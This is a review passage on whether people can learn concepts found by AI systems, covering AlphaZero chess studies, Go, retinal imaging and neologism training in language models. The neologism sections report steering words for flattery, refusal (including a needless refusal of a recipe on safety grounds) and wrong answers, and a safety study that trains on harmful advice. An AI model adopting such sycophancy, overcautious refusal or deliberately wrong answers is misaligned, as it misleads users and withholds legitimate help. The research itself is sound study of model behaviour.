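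This is a fair warning against dismissing a concept because its summary sounds familiar. But the same argument removes one of the main ways a critic could show that a concept is not new. If no description can count against novelty, evidence of novelty has to come from what people do, such as whether players who know all the familiar ideas a concept combines still fail to find the moves. The grandmaster study provides a little evidence of this kind.

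### Links to familiar concepts

The researchers also built a graph that links the new concepts to human-labelled concepts from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. Each link has a direction and a positive or negative weight, which depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

One new concept has a positive link to White's space, the area that White's pieces and pawns control, but the link from space back to the concept is negative. The researchers attribute this to the plan's aim of gaining space, which makes most sense when White has little of it. The concept also has positive links in both directions with recapturing, possibly because the plan wins material back later. The preprint also shows a link between a new concept and king safety.

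In one prototype of the concept linked to space, AlphaZero's network puts a bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which it could have reached at once. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still has the better game, because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. Without that pawn advance, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, as the researchers acknowledge, but using the first to prepare the second for a long-term advantage is unusual.

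The researchers draw a similar conclusion about AlphaZero's play in general. They suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, the new knowledge is mostly a matter of different priorities and combinations. It still meets their definition of a concept if a learner can acquire it and play better. But the published evidence better supports the modest claim that AlphaZero combines known ideas in ways that grandmasters rarely do than the stronger claim that it has ideas people lack.

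The graph alone cannot show whether a concept is new. In the preprint, 29% of all possible links are present. If links occurred independently at that rate, a concept tested against ten familiar ones would have at least one link about 97% of the time, so a link to a familiar concept is unsurprising. Such a link also does not show that familiar concepts fully explain the new one. A stronger test would use all the labelled concepts together to predict the new concept's strength in many positions. If the predictions were poor, the concept might contain something new, or the familiar concepts might combine in a way the prediction method cannot express.

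### Human concepts in deeper layers

Another way to look for a gap between human and machine concepts is to track human concepts through a network's layers. If they become hard to find in the layers that choose the move, something else may have replaced them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried this with a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network has 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It reads a position and a possible move as 79 tokens, or units of text, and computes 1,024 activations for each token at each layer.

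The researchers chose six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, including knight outposts, control of the centre and open files. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to distinguish positions with a concept from positions without it. The first adapts Schut and colleagues' sparse concept vectors, and the second is logistic regression. Both use a weighted sum of activations. The third is a small neural network that draws on all 79 tokens.

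In the early layers, logistic regression was right in 70–85% of cases. By layer 15, its accuracy had fallen to 50–65%. Guessing would achieve 50%. The other two probes showed the same general decline. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers resemble human thinking and that its deeper layers develop "alien representations".

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are of little use. They assembled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, with labels from expert players. When they trained the probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, the sparse vectors' accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper's abstract gives the general drop as 10–20%, but the drops in the detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

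The researchers take the drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns rather than understanding the concepts. The network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, which fits that view, but the drop may also occur because a probe trained on one kind of position transfers badly to another. Accuracy was often even lower when the researchers both trained and tested the probes on Chess960. They suggest that these positions are harder for the network to parse, but 40 examples per concept is also very little data for fitting a probe with 1,024 weights.

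The decline with depth is more relevant to machine-only concepts, and it has several ordinary explanations. Two of the three probes read only the final token, which the network uses to estimate the move's probability. By layer 15, that token may contain little beyond what the estimate requires, while information about outposts may remain at the board tokens. The third probe could have found it there, but it was by far the weakest even on standard positions, with accuracies of 57–67%. It gives each token one weight for all 1,024 of its activations, so it cannot read different information from different tokens.

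A concept may also remain in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Or the network may not keep the concept after using it. For example, once the outpost has raised the probability of a knight move, the network no longer needs a separate record of the outpost. This second explanation would fit Cruz's finding that information about later moves becomes harder to read in the last layer of Leela's network.

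Not every human concept fades with depth. McGrath and colleagues found that threats of checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer in AlphaZero. The studies used different networks, concepts and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. But they make it unlikely that networks generally have to lose human concepts to play well. Lomasov and colleagues compare layers within a single network, whose playing strength depends on all of them, so their data cannot show that stronger networks have concepts that are less human-like.

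An intervention could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could remove the direction for knight outposts at layer 5, where a probe can read it, and see whether the network's moves change in positions with an outpost. If they changed there but little in other positions, that would show that the network uses the concept even though it is hard to read at layer 15. If nothing changed, the early direction might play no part in choosing the move. To show that the deeper layers contain a machine-only concept, researchers would still have to find a direction there that influences the moves and that human concepts, separately or in combination, do not explain.

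## Teaching machine concepts to people

A concept that one network can learn from another may still be too hard for any person to learn. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the concepts that had passed their filters for teachability and novelty. They worked with four of the world's strongest chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four hold or have held a world championship title. The researchers suspected that only players at this level could learn something new to everyone. A weaker player might also learn an idea that top players already knew.

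### The grandmaster study

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing. Each puzzle was one of the concept's prototypes, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved a set of puzzles without help, which gave a baseline.
2. They went through the same puzzles again, this time with the continuations that AlphaZero's search had favoured.
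3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

A player with three concepts therefore went through 36 puzzles, and a player with four went through 48. Because the second phase repeated the puzzles from the first, they saw only 24 and 32 different positions, respectively.

The players never saw a name or description for any concept, which avoided the errors that a written explanation might introduce. Chess coaches often teach similarly, giving students a batch of puzzles on one theme. Each player received different concepts. The researchers could not know beforehand which ones people could learn, so they tried more concepts rather than testing the same few on everyone.

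The preprint reports the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Player | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total (by addition) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the fourth player's final result as 7 of 15. The reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, so the 15 may be a misprint. The difference hardly affects the total.

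### How much the scores can show

All four players improved, by 11 puzzles in total. Treating every answer as an independent trial gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 3 to 39 percentage points, so the effect could be very large or too small to notice. Even this range is too narrow, because answers from the same player or about the same concept tend to be correlated. Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles. The other three together went from 13 to 19 correct out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

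The journal version analyses the results by concept. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, seven times the reported standard error of 0.12. But that standard error is too small for the reported split. The least spread-out whole-number gains that fit both the split and the average are five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. These give a standard error of about 0.32, and any other set gives a larger one. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement. The count of 8 gains against 2 losses is weaker evidence, since ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

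A larger sample would make the improvement more certain but would not show what caused it. The study with people had no control group like the one the researchers used when they taught an earlier version of AlphaZero. The players may have learned from the solutions only that the natural move was often wrong and that they should look for a stranger one. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players routinely look for hidden ideas and are harder to influence in this way. That is plausible, but a champion who has just missed nine of twelve puzzles has probably also learned to expect unusual solutions on the test.

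The scoring also adds uncertainty, because a player who found a different but equally good move got no credit, and one who chose AlphaZero's move for an unrelated reason got full credit. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, but with only four puzzles per concept, one phase could easily have been harder by chance. They did not test the players again later or check whether the players used the ideas in their games. To protect the players' privacy, the researchers have not released individual answers, so nobody else can rescore them. They call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

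In a stronger trial, half the players could study concept A and the other half concept B, and everyone would then solve new puzzles for both. If each group improved more on the concept it studied, neither a general preference for strange moves nor an easier second test would explain the result. Other strong players could try the puzzles beforehand to measure their difficulty. An engine could score each answer by how much worse it is than the best move, and another test some weeks later could show what the players had retained.

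Such a trial would have to be much larger. Suppose half of the 21-point gain came from general practice and half from the specific concepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the half from the concepts at the usual 5% significance level, a trial comparing two groups would need roughly 340 answers from each. At 12 puzzles per player, that is 29 players per group, and more if each player's answers are correlated. Few players are as strong as these four, so the researchers would have to recruit weaker players, who might find the concepts too hard.

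### A concept that one player partly learned

One grandmaster's score on the puzzles for one concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. The researchers loosely describe the concept as tactically using an opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. One of its puzzles contains the bishop detour and queen sacrifice mentioned in the discussion of novelty.

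In that puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural choice that follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, where Black could attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then withdrew it to e3.

The detour leads to the same position as the direct move, with Black to play in both cases, except that Black's pawn is one square further forward. That pawn is one of those that will shelter Black's king, and it cannot move back, so the advance may hurt Black even though it looks like a free move.

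Black then castles, moving the king behind those pawns. The two sides exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight that was blocking a black bishop, so the bishop now attacks the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and a white bishop takes that bishop.

By the piece values that beginners learn, White has given up 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6. Even with the extra pawn from the centre, White is 2 points behind. White still has the better position because of the pawn on h6, but has no immediate checkmate and goes on bringing out pieces. A player could therefore calculate every move correctly and still reject the line because the final position looks bad.

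A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a small queen move to d2, which keeps a black knight out of e4 and protects f4. Several moves later, White gives up a pawn near its own king to gain space and open lines at a bad moment for Black. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the later pawn advance "not natural". In comments on other puzzles, a player described one as "something new" and another as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

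These remarks show that the players understood and admired individual plans, but not that anyone recognised a common idea behind them. The researchers concede that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The player who went from 0 to 2 may therefore have learned the concept, part of it, or something else that happened to help in two new positions.

The puzzles illustrate the researchers' view that people have fixed expectations about what matters in a position. Players learn early to keep their queen and protect their king, and this advice influences which moves they consider worth calculating. Nobody gave AlphaZero such advice or any values for the pieces.

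*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, suggests instead that strong players often know an idea and even see it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something important a few moves later. On this view, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's calculating ability more than its concepts. The post also gives a simpler reason for the bishop's detour. After the direct move, Black can exchange a knight and prepare to advance the f-pawn with a good position, but that advance is weaker with a pawn on h6.

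Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing players the position after the queen sacrifice and asking who is better. A player who judged it correctly but had missed the bishop move probably failed to calculate far enough. A player who thought White was losing lacked the relevant judgement, however well they calculated. The existing study scored only the first move, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Better calculation does not easily explain improvement on new puzzles, since calculating ability is unlikely to change much during such a short study. But seeing the solutions might have persuaded players to examine unusual moves for longer.

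### A concept that one player missed

Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a player did not learn. In one puzzle, the player found AlphaZero's move, which was to advance a white pawn to g4. In another, the player missed AlphaZero's move, which was to advance a pawn to a4, on the opposite side of the board.

Advancing a pawn gains space and can drive enemy pieces away, but the pawn can no longer guard the squares it leaves behind. To transfer a lesson from one of these puzzles to the other, the player would have to see why the gain outweighs the loss in both, even though the moves are on opposite sides of the board. Someone who finds only the move to g4 may have chosen it for an ordinary reason, such as starting an attack.

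A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, and it does not show that the concept is beyond human players. The researchers list overthinking as one factor that may have affected the scores. A player who considered AlphaZero's move and then decided against it would get the same zero as one who never thought of it. Four solved examples may also be too few to learn from, or the vector may combine several ideas that no person would group together.

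### Go players after AlphaGo

The chess study does not show whether people can use what they learn from a machine in real competition. Go provides much better evidence, although nobody was trying to teach players a particular concept.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to choose its own best move in each position and to estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. They then scored the player's decision as

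quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move led to a 55% chance of winning and the player's move led to 52%, for example, the decision would score 97. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs. They also adjusted for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger professionals does not by itself explain a rise in the scores.

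The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The researchers also identified each game's novel move, the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their collection. After 2016, novel moves abruptly began to come earlier, although the researchers had expected them to come later as the collection grew.

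A regression connects the two changes. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, leaving novel moves only 0.09 points worse on average. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chances that the player no longer gives away, though opponents improved too.

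The obvious objection is that players simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be of little help.
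- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, as if they had been played before 2016. If players had been copying these sequences, far fewer of their moves would now have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

None of these tests is perfect. A player who remembered a move from a different program, or KataGo's second choice, would count as disagreeing with KataGo. Players can also memorise local patterns and use them in new whole-board positions. But together the tests make pure memorisation unlikely, and the researchers claim only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

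The study has no control group either, because professionals everywhere gained access to strong programs at about the same time. Some other change in professional Go may explain the improvement in decision quality, but it would have to explain a sudden rise after decades with almost none. Shin and colleagues also report that another research group, Choi and colleagues (2022), confirmed the improvement. It is uncertain how much of it came from novel play, because the data show that the two rose together but not that one caused the other.

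This evidence covers far more decisions than the chess study, in real games over several years, but it does not show what the players learned. They could watch a program play and compare its evaluations with their own, and they seem to have improved without anyone extracting a concept vector. This makes the missing control in the chess study more important, because grandmasters might have learned just as much from a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves that had no concept in common.

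### Cues to sex in the retina

In one case from medical imaging, researchers did identify what people had to learn. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) report an accuracy of 86.5%, and 78.6% on images from an outside source. Eye doctors knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. The task has little medical value because sex is already in the patient's records, but it makes a good test because the correct answer does not depend on the network.

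In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes. They used visualisations of its decisions, such as maps of the areas that contributed most to an answer, to come up with possible differences between male and female eyes. Such maps can show that an area matters but not what about it matters, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas, which they turned into 14 hypotheses about measurable features.

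They tested the hypotheses on 100 photographs not used to train the network. Nine of the hypotheses showed a significant difference. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and confirmed five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker. The first four differences all describe a denser network of vessels, so they probably overlap a good deal.

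The second round mattered because four of the nine apparent discoveries failed it. It also makes the cues better established than any of the chess concepts, which nobody has described precisely enough to test this way.

Finally, Delavari and colleagues taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a short session. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63, meaning that the average gain was 2.63 times the standard deviation. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an account by the Vancouver research institute VCHRI, reports that both groups went from about 50% correct to about 66%. The effect size is large because people improved consistently, even though they still got about a third of the images wrong.

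Unlike in the chess study, an easier second set of images would not have raised the score to 66% unless people had learned something they could use on it. There are only two possible answers, so someone who knows no cues will get about half right whether the images are easy or hard. The researchers also knew each patient's sex independently, while the chess researchers had to treat AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

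However, the trained people closed only part of the gap to a network. Their improvement from 50% to 66% is a little under half of the way to the 86.5% that Korot and colleagues report, or a little over half of the way to the 78.6% they report on outside images. This comparison is rough because the studies used different photographs. People may apply the known cues imprecisely, and the network may use other cues. VCHRI notes that some cues remain undiscovered.

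The results also don't prove that the network uses the five confirmed cues. Its visualisations inspired the hypotheses, but the later tests measured differences between men's and women's eyes, not what happened inside the network. Researchers could check by altering the vessels or the brightness around the optic disc in an image and seeing whether the network's answer changes. A related study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, looks at eyes damaged by diabetes, where sex differences could matter more to doctors. Networks could also identify patients' sex from images of these eyes, and the study suggests that the disease may add cues that healthy eyes lack.

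The retinal cues are also a less extreme example of a machine concept. Doctors already had the words "vessel", "branch" and "dark", and only the connection with the patient's sex was new. A person could therefore give the learners an explicit rule, which nobody could do for the chess concepts.

### The learner's reach

The journal version justifies the choice of champions by Vygotsky's condition that a concept should lie just beyond what the learner can do unaided, in what he called the zone of proximal development. The researchers measured what the AlphaZero student already knew before teaching it, whereas with people they relied on the players' rank. The choice seems reasonable, since the players missed three quarters of the puzzles before studying them. But a low baseline shows only that they had something left to learn. To find the upper end of the zone, researchers would also have to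 measure how well players do with help, for example after seeing the first few moves of AlphaZero's plan. If a player still could not follow the plan, more examples of the same kind would probably help little.

Expertise mattered less in the retina work than in chess. Ophthalmologists started at the same level as non-experts and finished at about the same level as them. Perhaps medical training gave no advantage because the new cues depend on simple visual comparisons. Chess plans, by contrast, require a player to understand dozens of possible replies, so a beginner could hardly make sense of the examples, let alone generalise from them.

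Whether people can learn a concept also depends on how it is taught. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and saw only the lines the researchers had selected, so they could not try their own move and see how AlphaZero would refute it. The researchers suggest allowing this in future studies, since a player who sees why a natural move fails may understand the better one. AlphaZero could respond only with more moves, but a language model could in principle also answer questions about a concept in words.

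## Giving machine concepts new words in language models

The method that found candidate concepts in AlphaZero relies on two things that open-ended language does not provide. The first is a result for every game, from which AlphaZero learns to estimate which of two lines is better. An answer to "How do I get promoted?" has no final score. The second is a search that supplies rejected lines for comparison. A language model normally writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without exploring a tree of alternatives whose values a researcher could compare.

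Researchers can build substitutes for the outcome of a game. For example, they can have one model write ten answers to the same question and another model rate them. But a concept extracted from these ratings may only describe what the second model rates highly. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess than most conversation is, because software can often check the final answer.

It is also harder to show that a concept in a language model is new. AlphaZero trained without human games, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so an idea that surprises the researchers may come from a text they haven't read. But people can talk to a language model, so if they could attach a word to one of its concepts, they could use the word in a request and ask the model what it means.

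### The case for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose solving it with new words, or neologisms. A neologism could name a human concept for a model to follow or a machine concept for people to learn.

One of their reasons is that successful words have a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys little. They apply the same standard to explanations of networks. A record of every calculation is precise but doesn't help anyone understand the network, just as a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand the worm. The statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to understand, but too broad to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust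 it.

Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words will reduce confirmation bias, because researchers like to find human-like ideas in networks. For example, calling the "sentiment neuron" concept sentiment-M would remind researchers not to assume that it matches the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this bias affects safety research too. They argue that if researchers had really found a general concept of safety inside models, the teams that train models at the leading companies would be using it.

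Finally, a new word can be combined with other words. Suppose "good-M" stood for a model's own idea of a good answer, which matched the human idea except that it favoured length. A user could then ask for a short good-M answer and easily check whether the result was both good and short.

One objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough, and that people can't understand what they can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues reply that short words are easier to use and combine, which is a better argument that new words are convenient than that they are necessary. If a paragraph has the same effect on a model as a new word, the word is an abbreviation of the paragraph, and the difficult part is finding the paragraph.

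### How neologism learning works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The researchers added one token to the vocabulary and copied its embedding from an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They froze everything else and trained only this embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is not in the prompt.

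To give the word a meaning, the researchers take 700 questions from a public collection and add to each a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. They pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer in the model's usual style. A stronger model writes the chosen answers, following an explicit instruction such as to be as concise as possible. The examples don't include this instruction. Three samples per question give 2,100 examples.

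Training then adjusts the embedding to reduce a loss. Let *a* be the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer compared with the original model, and let *b* be the same change for the rejected answer. The loss is

−log σ(*β*(*a* − *b*)) − log σ(*βa*),

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) and *β* is a constant that sets the scale. (The paper prints a plus sign where the comparison with the original model needs a minus, apparently by mistake.)

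The first term falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. But training could lower this term by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell further. The second term prevents this because it falls only if the chosen answer becomes more likely. With *β* = 0.2, for example, *a* = 10 and *b* = −5 give a loss of about 0.18. With *a* = −10 and *b* = −40, the difference between the answers is twice as large, but the loss is about 2.13.

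### How well the words work

The researchers trained a word for each of seven concepts and tested it on 100 new questions. Some of the scores are simple counts, and others are ratings by a language model. To compare them, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training answers a word closes:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

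For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to 2 would close 98% of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
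| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The other two columns show the results of replacing the new word with the model's own description of it or with a synonym the model suggested. The new words themselves closed 92% of the gap on average, and only the word for long answers did badly. Training with a simpler loss that only made the chosen answers more likely closed 70%.

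The words were less reliable outside the sentence used in training. In tests with five of the concepts, using a word in that sentence closed 101% of the gap, compared with 75% on average in other phrasings and 52% when a request contained two new words. Training with several phrasings raised the figure for other phrasings to 96% and the figure for two new words to 76%. The new words can therefore be combined with ordinary language and with each other, but doing this well requires varied training.

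An ordinary instruction may work just as well as a new word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a model from another company. The new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the plain instruction used to generate the training answers closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7% and the word 69.2%.

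In other cases, plain instructions failed. When Hewitt and colleagues asked an earlier Gemma model for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, it never complied on the test questions. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word. They also had the model repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 attempts. Random guessing would have a 69% chance in 10 attempts. A trained word for variety greatly improved the model's chances.

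These are failures to follow a clear request, since "600 words" needs no better name. The training examples probably helped more than the new vocabulary, and examples alone are sometimes enough. Hewitt and colleagues tested five of the seven concepts by putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word. Gemma closed only 46% of the gap this way, but Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, closed 96%.

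### Asking the model what a word means

After training, the researchers asked Gemma what the new words meant, a step they call self-verbalization. Although no training example described the words, Gemma wrote that the word for wrong answers produces answers that lack complete, coherent or meaningful content, and compared these answers to "a digital shrug".

A model can also make up a fluent description unrelated to the word. Hewitt and colleagues therefore use plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in a prompt with the model's description and measure whether the description changes the answers in the same way the word does.

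To get a long description, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and wrote the start of each reply so that it would address the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the replies into a single instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, which supports the objection that a long enough description can replace a new word. But people had written an instruction for each concept before training began, so an adequate description was certain to exist, and the result provides little evidence about concepts that nobody has described.

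It also doesn't show that Gemma understands its own behaviour, because its replies can display the behaviour as well as describe it. A reply about flattery may itself be flattering, and Gemini could infer the instruction from that. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". They could check by giving Gemini only replies that Gemma wrote on unrelated subjects under the influence of the new word, and seeing how good an instruction Gemini produces.

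Another problem is that the description for wrong answers covers confused or unhelpful replies, sometimes just a random word or string of characters, whereas the examples were meant to contain factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description scored 127%, more than the examples themselves, because a judge who rates only how wrong an answer is will give nonsense a high mark. A description can therefore have the measured effect, and get a good plug-in score, without meaning the same as the word.

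Single synonyms did much worse, and some seem to reflect the word that training started from. The new word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". That new word closed 103% of the gap but its best synonym closed 5%, so its synonyms seem to miss what training added.

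### The "lack" answer

The strangest synonym came from an informal early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers prompted Gemma for ten synonyms, its output included "no", "lack" and "absence", along with a made-up etymology in which the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though that model's vocabulary had never contained the new word. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma gave little more than three ingredients and the instruction to repeat.

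Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems to people unrelated to the concept but has a similar effect on models. Other synonyms for the same concept provide a rough test of whether any odd word in that position would shorten the answers. "Record" left the average at 42.8 sentences, but "text" reduced it to 17.7, almost as much as "lack", so the effect is neither universal nor unique to "lack".

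People might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out. The researchers could have asked some people to write one to see how far the human and machine meanings differ. Both models come from Google, so they may share the association through similar training data, and the result might not extend to other companies' models.

Even if it does, "lack" is not evidence of a machine-only concept, because the concept, brevity, is a familiar one and only its connection with the word is new. The case is more useful as a warning that a model can respond consistently to a word in a sense a human reader would miss.

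### Words defined by a model's own scores

In nearly all these experiments, people chose the concept first. The results show that a word can represent a known concept and that a model can sometimes describe it, but not that the method can discover a concept nobody had in mind. Two experiments come closer to discovery because they used a model's scores to select the example answers.

The earlier of the two is in the position paper, where Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word, "good-M", for answers that Gemma itself scores highly. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The training then used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Requests for "extremely good-M" answers produced effusive replies that averaged 3.8 out of 5. Requests for "extremely not good-M" answers produced replies that averaged 3.2, including a refusal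 to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The training data contained no such negative requests, but refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers.

This lets people explore a model's preferences without guessing them beforehand. However, the difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The main text also doesn't compare good-M with the ordinary word "good", so it is unclear whether the new word captures anything that the old one doesn't.

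In the later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "likely" answers. An answer counts as likely if Gemini gives it a higher average probability than a reference answer, by a set margin. People can define this property exactly, but few could say what such answers look like. The researchers trained the word together with two others, one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. Gemma produced a likely answer 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and no new word, and 67% of the time with the word.

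Much of this improvement may come from brevity. When the researchers asked for a likely answer, 63% of the results were also short. When they used only the word for short answers, 72% of the results were likely, a higher share than when they used the word for "likely" itself.

The requests for numbers provide better evidence that the word for "likely" also means something else. With the word for numerical answers alone, 10% of the results were likely. Adding the word for "likely" raised this to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at 4–5%. The word therefore seems to carry information besides "be short", which nobody has put into words. The main text does not report what Gemma wrote when asked about the word, or whether such a description passed a plug-in evaluation.

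A full search for machine concepts would also take the contrast from the model. Researchers could, for example, collect questions that an early and a late version of a model answer differently, much as the chess study compared two versions of AlphaZero. They could group the differences, train a word for each group and ask the model what each word means. Some groups would match familiar concepts, such as "longer" or "more polite", so researchers would still need to test whether each concept is new and can be taught.

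### Later work on neologisms

Later research has mostly extended what people can do with the new words. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes using new tokens to teach a model skills without changing its weights, so the model cannot lose skills it already has. The aim is to have tokens that can be trained separately and then used together without further training. Park and colleagues' results show that new words do not always combine well. When they used both of their words in one request, the word for short answers still worked well, but the share of the gap closed for child-friendly answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

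*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) applies new words to safety. In ordinary inoculation prompting, developers train a model on harmful examples under an instruction that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model then shows the behaviour much less without the instruction, but a user can bring it back by typing something similar. Africa and Holmes use a new word as the instruction and delete its embedding before release. In one test with reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction led to misaligned answers 32% of the time after an existing form of inoculation, but 0.1% of the time after theirs. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

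Their pilot experiments also raise a problem for a shared vocabulary. They tested whether a model could recognise its new word's concept in answers it had not seen and consistently choose which of two answers showed more of it. Models that learned the word only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 test conditions. Models that learned it through questions, such as whether an answer contains the concept, passed in 17 of 18 runs. The experiments covered only small models and three concepts, but they suggest that a model may respond to a word as an instruction without being able to use it to identify the concept.

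Africa and Holmes also compared the internal state that their word produces with the states produced by about 1,040 typed prompts, including the model's own synonyms. On the sports and finance tasks, no prompt produced a state close to the word's. This gap does not establish that some meanings lie beyond existing words, because the researchers partly created it. On two of the three models, the word lay near ordinary prompts until they trained the model on the harmful examples. They also chose the harmful traits themselves, and traits such as giving reckless advice can already be described in ordinary words.

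### Models as teachers

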